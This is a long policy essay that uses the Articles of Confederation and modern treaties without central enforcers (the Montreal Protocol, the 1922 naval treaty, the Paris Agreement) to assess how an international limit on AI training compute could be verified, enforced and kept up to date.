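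However, the states sometimes broke their duties to refrain from acting. The peace treaty forbade them to obstruct British creditors, but Virginians owed those creditors more than £2 million, nearly half of what all Americans owed them, and Virginia's legislature barred suits to collect it. In his *Vices* memorandum of 1787, Madison also listed wars and treaties that Georgia had made with Native American nations, agreements that Virginia and Maryland had reached without the consent of Congress, and troops that Massachusetts had raised. Obeying these prohibitions required no spending, so states could not plead poverty, but they still violated them when they had something to gain.

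Each party to a compute limit could also answer a breach in kind. If Connecticut withheld money because New Jersey had done so, the army and the public creditors bore the loss, and New Jersey was hardly affected. But if China exceeded a compute limit, the United States could do the same and reduce China's advantage, without waiting for a vote in any international body. The prospect of such a response deterred cheating in the repeated-game example.

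But replies in kind can also make a breach last for years, as they did with the frontier forts. According to Gould, Britain sent the order to keep the forts on 8 April 1784, a day before the king ratified the peace treaty. Virginia meant its bar on creditors' suits to last until the forts were in American hands, and it also made payment depend on compensation for enslaved people who had escaped with the British army. A reply in kind would be more dangerous under a compute limit, because it would mean two oversized training runs instead of one. The parties would do better to agree in advance on a small response and on what would end it.

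Finally, a party may fear the danger for its own sake. Hass and Edelman say both governments worry about terrorists or criminals using AI to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. Edelman finds it significant that people in Beijing now say the technology is moving faster than their government can manage.

Such fears are a reason to act even if the other side does not, but they are a stronger reason for some agreements than for others. A government that worries about terrorists can guard its models more carefully and still train larger ones. It would accept a compute limit for its own protection only if it feared what its own developers might create, and there is less evidence that either government does.

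### Rivals inside the agreement

The danger that brought the American states together came from outside the union, so a Massachusetts regiment fighting Britain also made Virginia safer. The parties that matter most to a compute limit, the United States and China, are each other's main rivals. For each government, much of the danger from AI is that the other might get ahead. If one side keeps the limit and the other cheats, the honest side has helped its adversary. This is probably the most important difference, and it makes an AI agreement harder to keep than the Articles were.

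Compliance with an AI treaty would also be harder to check than compliance with the Articles. Congress could count the money a state paid without learning anything the state wanted to hide. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that inspecting AI would mean giving outsiders access to secret model weights and training processes, or at least to the institutions that oversee them. A government may want to keep even the number of parameters in a model, a measure of its size, from its rivals. Governments may therefore refuse verification even when it is technically possible.

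A group of allies could avoid much of this distrust. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that democracies coordinate their rules, share advanced chips and restrict adversaries' access to them. Such a coalition would resemble the American union more closely than a global treaty, because its members would face the same outside rival. They might trust one another's inspectors and have reason to help each other.

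Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that verification has to reach the places where the risks are, including countries the members do not trust. An outside threat would also make it harder for members to keep a compute limit on their own development. The British threat gave the states a reason to send the soldiers Congress wanted, whereas a Chinese threat would give coalition members a reason to train the larger models the limit would forbid. The Chinese threat would, however, help members agree on sharing chips or protecting secrets.

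Rivals can still reach agreements. Ryan notes that governments designed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, and its inspection system for rivals as well as friends. Hass and Edelman say their dialogue with Chinese experts has rested on mutual interest rather than trust. But an agreement among rivals has to depend more on mutual interest than the American union did in 1781, when the members were also allies.

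### Leaving the agreement, and the time to repair it

The Articles called the union perpetual and gave no state a right to leave. Modern treaties usually allow withdrawal. A member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

A right to leave makes governments more willing to join, and a notice period gives the others a little time to react. But it also lets a party obey the limit while it is behind and leave when it is ready to take the lead. If an agreement restricted only training runs, a government could lawfully collect chips for years, give notice, and start a very large run as soon as the notice period ended. A limit on the computing power held in one place would make this harder.

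The states had no right to leave the union, but they could stay in it and stop paying, so the promise of permanence did little for compliance. It may have encouraged reform, because states that expected to stay together had more reason to fix the union's problems than treaty members that can withdraw.

They also had time to find one, since a little over six years passed between March 1781, when the Articles came into force, and the meeting in Philadelphia. Rakove dates Hamilton's idea of a national convention to 1780. Hamilton drafted resolutions for one in 1783 but dropped them for lack of support. Congress proposed amendments in 1781, 1783 and 1784, but all of them failed, and the leading reformers did not give up on the amendment procedure until 1786.

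The delay was expensive, but it did not make the proposals obsolete. Congress first asked for a 5 per cent duty on imports in 1781, and in 1789 the new federal government adopted 5 per cent as the rate for most goods.

A compute limit would go out of date much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Six years is 72 months, or eight doublings, and eight doublings multiply the original figure by 256. Growth may slow, but six years would still bring a large change at a much lower rate:

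| Doubling time | Doublings in six years | Growth in computing power sold per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 8 | 256-fold |
| 12 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 18 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| 24 months | 3 | 8-fold |

If a training run at the agreed limit needs 1 per cent of the chips sold in one quarter, then after six years at the present pace the same run would need about 0.004 per cent of a quarter's sales. Many more companies could then afford to break the limit, and inspectors would have to find a much smaller share of the world's chips.

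Leicht adds that governments' priorities change while they negotiate. The European Union's AI Act began as technical rules for products, but politicians reopened earlier compromises when AI became a major economic and political issue, and the act nearly failed. In Leicht's view, governments are likely to agree on AI only after a crisis, so experts should prepare short proposals that leaders can adopt quickly. The American reformers did something similar in 1786, when too few delegates came to Annapolis to discuss trade and Hamilton already had a six-year-old plan for a general convention.

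### The objection from a single failure

A sceptic could accept all these comparisons and still object that the Articles are one case, which writers choose because it failed and Americans replaced it. People who look only for failures will find one whether nine in ten unions without enforcement fail or only one in ten does, so finding one does not help to show how often such unions fail.

Other unions lasted much longer. Confederations were the dominant form of federal arrangement from the sixth century BC until the eighteenth century, according to a history published by the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs. The Dutch Republic, which also relied on quotas from its provinces, survived for two centuries. The province of Holland paid more than half of the total, so the Dutch may have been one of Olson's privileged groups, in which a single member gains enough to carry much of the cost.

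The replacement of the Articles was not inevitable. Every other state had accepted the second impost in some form when New York attached its conditions in 1786. Rakove thinks reformers were not unrealistic to expect the amendments to pass eventually. If New York had agreed, Congress might have had a steady income and the Articles might have lasted for decades. People would then cite them as proof that a loose union can reform itself.

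The Federalists relied on more than the American case. The University of Louisville's *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation* explains that their essays compared the Articles with earlier confederations and found the same faults in both. But the Federalists were campaigning for a new constitution, which gave them a strong reason to emphasize the failures.

The Articles contain many cases of compliance and noncompliance, so they are useful evidence even if writers chose them because the Confederation collapsed. Over more than ten years, thirteen states faced demands for coin, paper money and soldiers, and they met some of these demands and not others. States contributed more when the army was near or when their own citizens held federal debt, and they returned old Continental dollars ahead of schedule while sending little coin. Writers' choice of a failed union does not explain these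 differences, which are evidence about what makes members comply.

The American record can help identify which promises members of an AI agreement are likely to break and why, but it is not enough to estimate the odds that the agreement would fail. That requires a comparison with other agreements that lacked a central enforcer, including those that lasted.

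## How modern treaties without a central enforcer have fared

Almost no treaty has a central enforcer, yet governments comply with many of them. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) points out that people often repeat this remark but nobody has backed it with evidence. Anyone who tried would have to decide how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Scholars have therefore argued less about how often countries comply than about why they do.

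### Countries that mean to comply

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes assume that governments generally intend to keep their treaties. No country has to sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and long negotiations give its ministries time to work out what those interests are. Once the treaty is in force, officials tend to follow it as they follow other rules, because they have no time to reargue every decision.

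On this view, few breaches come from a decision to cheat. A treaty's wording may be ambiguous, or a government may lack the means to comply or need years to change how its industries work. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the rest were developing countries without the necessary expertise.

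Other scholars call this the managerial school, because its members treat a missed obligation as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. They recommend clearer rules, money and technical help for countries that need it, and openness about what each country is doing. Openness can deter even a country that intends to cheat, because it gains less if the others soon find out.

Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty can survive some cheating, much as American highways still work when drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove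 the radar.

The Americans complained, but they also made settling the dispute a condition for progress on future arms agreements. This was a kind of penalty, although the treaty did not provide for it, so the case is weaker evidence than it first appears that persuasion alone works.

### Countries that promise little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high and penalties are rare, but deny that penalties are therefore unnecessary. Compliance may be high because governments avoid treaties that would need enforcement. They give the analogy of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by three-quarters. She concludes that rehearsals are useless because the district's orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district, but they may have switched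 from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play.

Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. In their mathematical example, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. If one cheats on a deal to cut tariffs, the other abandons the deal for a set number of periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut.

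As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the value of the deal, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to abandon the deal permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Deeper cuts would need a further penalty, such as losing something the countries value outside the deal.

Cold War arms treaties partly support this argument. A 1972 interim agreement froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. The 1979 treaty that followed allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. But the 1991 START treaty cut warheads by about 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. They may be right, but this reply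 makes their theory hard to refute, because nobody can observe what a country would have done without a treaty.

Their case is stronger on oil pollution, which the managerial school also claims as a success. From 1954 to 1978, an international rule limited how much oil tankers could discharge, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, so that ships would no longer pump oily water overboard. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but owners complied almost perfectly. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Because the change made breaches both visible and expensive, the case does not show which mattered more.

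### What each theory implies for requisitions and AI standards

If the managerial school is right, we would expect states to have defaulted on requisitions mainly where the demand was unclear or they had no coin. Congress did lack reliable land valuations, and coin was scarce. The remedy would have been better accounts and easier ways to pay. Easier payment did help once Congress accepted indents without coin.

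If Downs and colleagues are right, the American states should have met the easy demands and neglected the others. This prediction fits more of the record, since the states returned nearly worthless Continental dollars to Congress but sent it little coin.

Chayes and Chayes argue that if breaches are endemic, the original bargain probably did not reflect the interests of those living under it. That fairly describes the Articles after 1783, when a wartime agreement had become mostly a way of paying off debts. But the diagnosis would not have helped the states much, because the unanimity rule kept them from making a new bargain.

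Both theories imply that AI developers will keep promises that match what they already do. Many of the promises in the American pledge of September 2026 were of this kind. The theories differ about what to do when a developer falls short. If a company failed to secure its model weights, Chayes and Chayes would ask whether the standard was clear and whether the company had the skills to meet it, while Downs and colleagues would ask how much the company had saved by not meeting it.

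The disagreement matters most for a compute limit. On the managerial view, governments could start with a generous limit and good reporting, then tighten it as they gained experience. On the other view, good compliance with a generous limit would be almost no evidence of whether governments would comply with a strict one.

### What studies of treaty effects have found

Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer, led a ten-year study of what treaties achieve, published in PNAS in 2022. His team searched eleven databases and, among 24,096 records, found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, as he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to his co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International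 Treaties Work?* Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* wrongly says the study analyzed 250,000 agreements, which is roughly the number of treaties in existence.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty from 1947 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995, was associated with less.

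Outside trade and finance, the team compared treaties with and without four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority, such as a fine or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement.

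These results support Downs and colleagues. They fit less well with the view of Chayes and Chayes, who expected openness to produce much of the compliance. The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, confirms that the comparison of treaties by enforcement was planned before there were any results, which makes it less likely that the researchers found the pattern by chance. But the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, and Poirier's later definition leaves it out.

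A treaty with no measurable effect may have achieved nothing, or researchers may have had too little data to detect its effect. To compare outcomes as different as trade and health, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. A small effect can therefore score higher than a large one if it is estimated from more data, and trade economists have a lot of data. Governments also choose which treaties include sanctions. If they include them mainly in treaties they already intend to follow, sanctions will look more effective than they are.

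Even the finding on trade is open to question. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, by Campos, Larch and colleagues, gathered 2,547 estimates from 71 papers because earlier estimates had differed in size and even in direction. Countries can also punish a partner that breaks a trade treaty by raising their own tariffs, even if the treaty has no enforcement clause. Downs and colleagues report that the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT between 1974 and 1994. This ability to retaliate may explain why formal enforcement made no difference in Poirier and Hoffman's trade results.

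Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. Kavanagh, Wenham and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful, arguing in *Increasing compliance with international pandemic law* that several kinds of mechanisms have worked in fields such as tobacco control and human rights, and that health treaties have used only a few of them.

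Hoffman's team also found larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and no effects when they measured from its entry into force. Poirier suggests that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. Alternatively, governments may sign treaties that commit them to what they were about to do anyway, as Downs and colleagues suspected of the Montreal Protocol.

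### The Montreal Protocol

In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later, at Montreal, they agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying ozone. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and added other chemicals to the list of controlled substances.

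Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that producers were already prepared to make the Montreal Protocol's early cuts, and most of those cuts came before governments had ratified it. This explains the later cuts less convincingly. The 1990 decision doubled the required cut, and developing countries, which had ten extra years to comply, had yet to make most of their reductions. *Lessons for COP30* puts the eventual reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 98 per cent. If manufacturers developed substitutes because they expected the rules to tighten, then the negotiations caused some of what they seemed willing to do anyway.

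The Montreal Protocol made it costly to stay out. Its members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. As membership grew, countries outside the treaty lost suppliers and customers, much as Rhode Island stood to lose its trade in 1790. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, which covers 647 agreements, finds that agreements restricting economic activities tend to have more amendments. The restrictions may not be the cause, since governments that want strong rules may be more willing both to restrict trade and to amend the treaty later.

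The Montreal Protocol was also the first treaty whose members agreed to pay a significant part of developing countries' extra compliance costs. The money helped governments that could not otherwise have complied, and they stood to lose it if they stopped trying.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty. They can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision then binds every member. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In practice the members decide by consensus, but a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it.

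Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production and consumption of ozone-depleting gases, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

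In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop producing ozone-depleting chemicals by the Montreal Protocol's deadline. The other members pressured it by restricting its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped by paying to close the factories that made them. The factories had closed by the end of 2000. The protocol is still in force, every UN member belongs to it, and since 2019 it has also covered hydrofluorocarbons, the climate-warming gases that replaced CFCs.

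### The naval treaty of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty, which five powers signed in February 1922, was a harder test because it limited rivals' main weapons. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the powers agreed to build none for ten years. The treaty provided for no inspectors or penalties. The main deterrent was that if one navy built too many ships, the others could do the same.

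A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so each navy could count the others' ships fairly well. The powers broadly kept to the limits on numbers while the treaty lasted. They cheated more on weight, which nobody could judge reliably from the dockside. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each about a fifth heavier than announced. British officials discovered *Gorizia*'s excess weight only in 1936, when it put in at Gibraltar for repairs.

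Ambiguity also contributed to this. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit for such ships. The US Navy justified the excess by citing a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Downs and colleagues also count the giant Japanese battleship *Yamato* as a breach, but Japan began building it in November 1937, after the treaty had expired.

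American officials missed most of Japan's breaches, and domestic politics kept them from responding to some of those they knew about or suspected. Meanwhile the powers competed in building cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. A second treaty, in 1930, capped the cruiser fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan. By then many Japanese officers resented having to accept a smaller navy than Britain's or America's. At the end of 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the first treaty, which expired on 31 December 1936.

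The managerial school can explain the dispute over the American carriers but not the secretly oversized cruisers, whose designers knew they were exceeding the limit. Japan kept to the treaty's limit on battleship numbers for more than a decade, even as its officers grew to resent it, which is evidence against the view that agreements between rivals are worthless. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that countries cheat when their security or prosperity is in danger, and that AI agreements will never bind "illiberal nations". Their argument fits the end of the treaty better. Once Japan's leaders decided that the treaty no longer served them, they could leave lawfully, and the other powers had no way to keep them in.

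### The Paris Agreement

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 sets a shared aim of keeping global warming well below 2°C, but each government chooses its own emissions target. Governments must submit new targets every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet them. This is looser than a requisition under the Articles and closer to the Seoul commitments on AI, under which each company sets its own thresholds.

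*Beyond Pledge and Review* describes three mechanisms that are meant to sustain the system: regular reports by each country, a collective review called the global stocktake, and a compliance committee that can offer help but cannot punish. Anyone can see that a pledge is late or a report is missing, but a government that misses its target risks only criticism.

Supporters of the Paris Agreement hoped that peer pressure would make governments raise their targets over time. *Beyond Pledge and Review* cites doubts that targets will rise far enough, and a warning that the agreement could collapse. It also cites research suggesting that governments pledge cautiously and may do better than they promised, and that preparing a pledge pushes them to make climate policy at home. *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond* makes a broader case for this approach, arguing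 that formal dispute procedures are a poor fit for a danger all countries share because they often deal with quarrels between two countries after the damage has happened.

The results so far give more support to the doubters. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets. In November 2025, the UN Environment Programme projected that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if every country met its pledges, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. Projections from 2015 were higher, but the falling price of solar power accounts for part of the improvement. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, without breaking any rule or facing any penalty. Nearly all the other countries have stayed in.

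Governments still make treaties without a central enforcer, such as the one on preparing for pandemics that they adopted in May 2025. Deol, Hannon and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* that voluntary reporting often fails, and they call for someone to monitor what governments do.

### What took the place of a central enforcer

| Agreement | Who could see a breach | What a breach could cost |
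|---|---|---|
| Requisitions, 1781–89 | The Treasury, for payments in coin | Blame |
| Tanker equipment rules, from 1978 | Port inspectors | Detention, at about $20,000 a day |
| World trade rules | Exporters who lost sales | Retaliatory tariffs |
| Montreal Protocol | Other members, from reports; scientists, from the air | Lost trade or aid |
| Naval treaty, 1922–36 | Rival navies, for numbers but less for weight | More ships in rival navies |
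| Paris Agreement | Anyone, for late pledges and reports | Criticism |

The tanker rules and the Montreal Protocol, which have the best records here, made breaches visible and subject to penalties. Visibility alone did not get the states to pay Congress's requisitions in full. National governments imposed the treaty penalties through officials they already had, such as customs officers and port authorities. They had the leverage to do so because tankers need to enter ports and chemical companies need customers abroad.

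How breaches are detected also matters. Kavanagh and colleagues compare some mechanisms to a police patrol, which looks for breaches before anyone complains, and others to a fire alarm, which depends on someone noticing the harm. Trade rules can rely on alarms because an exporter shut out of a market soon complains. An oil discharge far out at sea may have no witness, so the tanker rules needed inspectors.

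Penalties imposed by governments can stop working if a powerful country loses interest in them. The WTO made retaliation easier to authorise than it had been under GATT, where either party to a dispute could block a ruling. But appointing WTO appeal judges requires consensus, and the United States has blocked new appointments, so the WTO has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A country that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing.

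Treaty designers also choose which countries to admit. Downs and colleagues suggest that countries wanting strict rules might admit only those unlikely to break them, and Poirier and Hoffman find signs that treaties from smaller negotiating forums achieve more. The Montreal Protocol is an exception that combines strict rules with universal membership, but it offered poorer countries money to join and used trade limits to discourage countries from staying out.

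Penalties and inspections don't fully explain any of these results. Downs and colleagues think changes in technology, prices, politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than penalties and dispute procedures combined. Substitutes for CFCs made the ozone rules cheaper to follow. Price changes can also undermine a treaty. Downs and colleagues saw the limits on nuclear weapons weakening in the 1990s because such weapons had become cheaper to make.

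Negotiators have more control over what they limit. The tanker rules improved when governments stopped trying to measure oil at sea and required equipment that an inspector could see in port. The naval powers could count battleships more easily than weigh cruisers. A limit on something visible is easier to keep because the parties can tell when someone has broken it, but it may miss part of the harm, since a tanker with the right tanks can still run aground and spill its cargo.

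## Applying checks and penalties to a limit on AI computing power

Governments brought tanker discharges and ozone-depleting gases under control once breaches were visible and heavily penalized. If an international body only recommended a compute limit, outsiders might never notice a breach, and the developer responsible would face no penalty. Several groups of researchers have worked out what governments would have to add to such a limit, starting with a definition of what to count.

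### What the limit would count

A compute limit can cap the size of a training run or the amount of hardware that anyone holds in one place. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Hardware is usually measured in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors limits on computing power over tests of finished models. Governments can apply a limit before a dangerous model exists, whereas a test comes later and can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

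The proposals differ a thousandfold on where to set the limit. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, sets it at 10²⁷, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of eight proposals (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The lowest limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose that limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

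The draft combines its limit on computation with a cap on hardware. Anyone with more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half its top speed, would need about four years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations. Breaking that limit with unmonitored chips in one place would therefore be impractical. But the same chips would need only two weeks to reach 10²² operations, above which the draft requires inspectors to approve a run. Small groups could therefore carry out some runs that need approval without anyone noticing.

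### Why large runs looked countable, and what is changing

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size.

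Better algorithms weaken the link between computing power and danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, so governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly to keep it equally strict. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

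Developers can also get more from a model without a large new training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a company could train a "teacher" model above a threshold, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that complies. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, and a model can perform better if it does more computation when answering.

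Training no longer has to happen in one place. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, and one project exchanged data between its sites only once every 38 minutes. Researchers calculated that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. If such methods come to work well on gaming chips, inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer chips from their analysis, so their findings apply only to specialised AI hardware.

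Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting research into better algorithms, more efficient chips and distributed training. Governments would track where AI researchers worked and interview some of them. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the limit would otherwise stop working. Anyone who supports a very long-lasting compute limit has to accept similar restrictions or explain how the limit would stay effective as algorithms improve.

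### What each kind of check can establish

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss | State of readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns a chip and where it should be | Chips sold before the register began; what any chip is doing | Possible within a few years |
| Inspection of declared sites | Whether the listed chips are there and, with more access, what they are doing | Undeclared sites | Inspectors could start now; most ways of checking the work need development |
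| Measures built into chips | Where a chip is and how much computation it has done | Older chips; expert tampering | Location checks are close; secure meters are years away |
| Intelligence gathering | Sites that nobody declared | Small or disguised sites | In use, but weak on small sites |

A register is most useful for new chips, which inspectors can follow from a few factories. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but the data centres it identified held only 15 per cent of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

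Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. Governments could begin this immediately, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Finding out what the chips are doing requires further checks. The operator could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs elsewhere to check that the results match. They would then assess whether any unexplained chip time was long enough for a banned training run.

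Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in thirty days. If inspectors can account for 700,000 of them, the other 20,000 are enough for about 3.6 × 10²² operations at half speed. This site could not have broken a limit of 10²⁴ operations alone, but 29 similar sites could have done so by pooling their unexplained hours. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly all the chip-hours at every site, or restrict the flow of data between sites so that the chips could answer users' questions but not train a model together.

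The reruns need a data centre that both sides trust to keep the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Software can also recognise training from a chip's power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. If these methods fail, inspectors can have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off.

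Measures built into chips would reduce the need for visits. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a later reply implies a greater distance. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A secure meter that counts operations is much further off. Chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop one, then another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

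A government could tamper with the meters in chips it owned. Ansari thinks even a powerful state would find it impractical to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and is more worried about a hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing. The meters do not have to be unbreakable if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find later, as it does with the seals on nuclear material.

Undeclared sites are the hardest problem. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them. With deliberate concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. The following times assume that the chips run at half their top speed:

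| H100s at a hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | 640 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

A looser limit is much easier to check. To break a limit of 10²⁷ within a year, a government would have to hide a site of well over 10,000 chips. It could break a limit of 10²⁴ in just over three weeks with 1,000 chips, too few for satellites to pick out. The strictest drafts therefore depend heavily on finding hidden chips before anyone uses them, the check that works least well today. Human sources may help more than satellites, because a secret project needs staff. Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad.

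### How the drafts deal with the faults of the Articles

MIRI researchers have written two versions of a treaty. The earlier is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues published the later one in November 2025. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses on how a compute limit should end, and assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed it.

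| | Articles of Confederation | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major decisions | Nine of thirteen states | Usually a majority of a fifteen-member council | The United States and China must agree | The parties, or a chosen group of them, agree on when to raise the limit |
| Amendments | All thirteen legislatures | Any party can block | The United States and China must agree | Not covered |
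| Funding | Requisitions on every state | Assessed dues from every party | Assessed dues from council members | Not covered |
| Checks | Congress counted what arrived | Register, inspectors, intelligence | The same, with separate American and Chinese checks | Assumes a limit like that of Scher and colleagues |
| Penalties | None | Sanctions, then force | Sanctions, then force | Mainly loss of reputation |
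| Leaving | No right to leave | 12 months' notice, after giving up large chip clusters | The same | 4 months' notice |

The book's draft brings back the unanimity rule for amendments in a milder form. An amendment recommended by the council passes unless a party objects within ninety days, whereas under the Articles a legislature could block a change by doing nothing. The draft also doesn't require this procedure for the numbers that will go out of date fastest. A majority of the council can change the training limit, and the head of the agency can change it alone for thirty days in an emergency. If the Articles had let Congress adjust an import duty this way, Rhode Island and New York would have had much less power over it.

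Scher and colleagues give up equal votes almost entirely. At first only the United States and China would sit on the council, and they could amend the agreement without any other party's consent. This fits the distribution of computing power, but each could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory. In the earlier draft, eight of fifteen votes would be enough to order one. To make up for the veto, the later draft lets each power run its own verification and requires inspectors from both to approve in writing any run above 10²² operations. Either side's refusal is therefore enough to stop a declared run, but not a hidden one.

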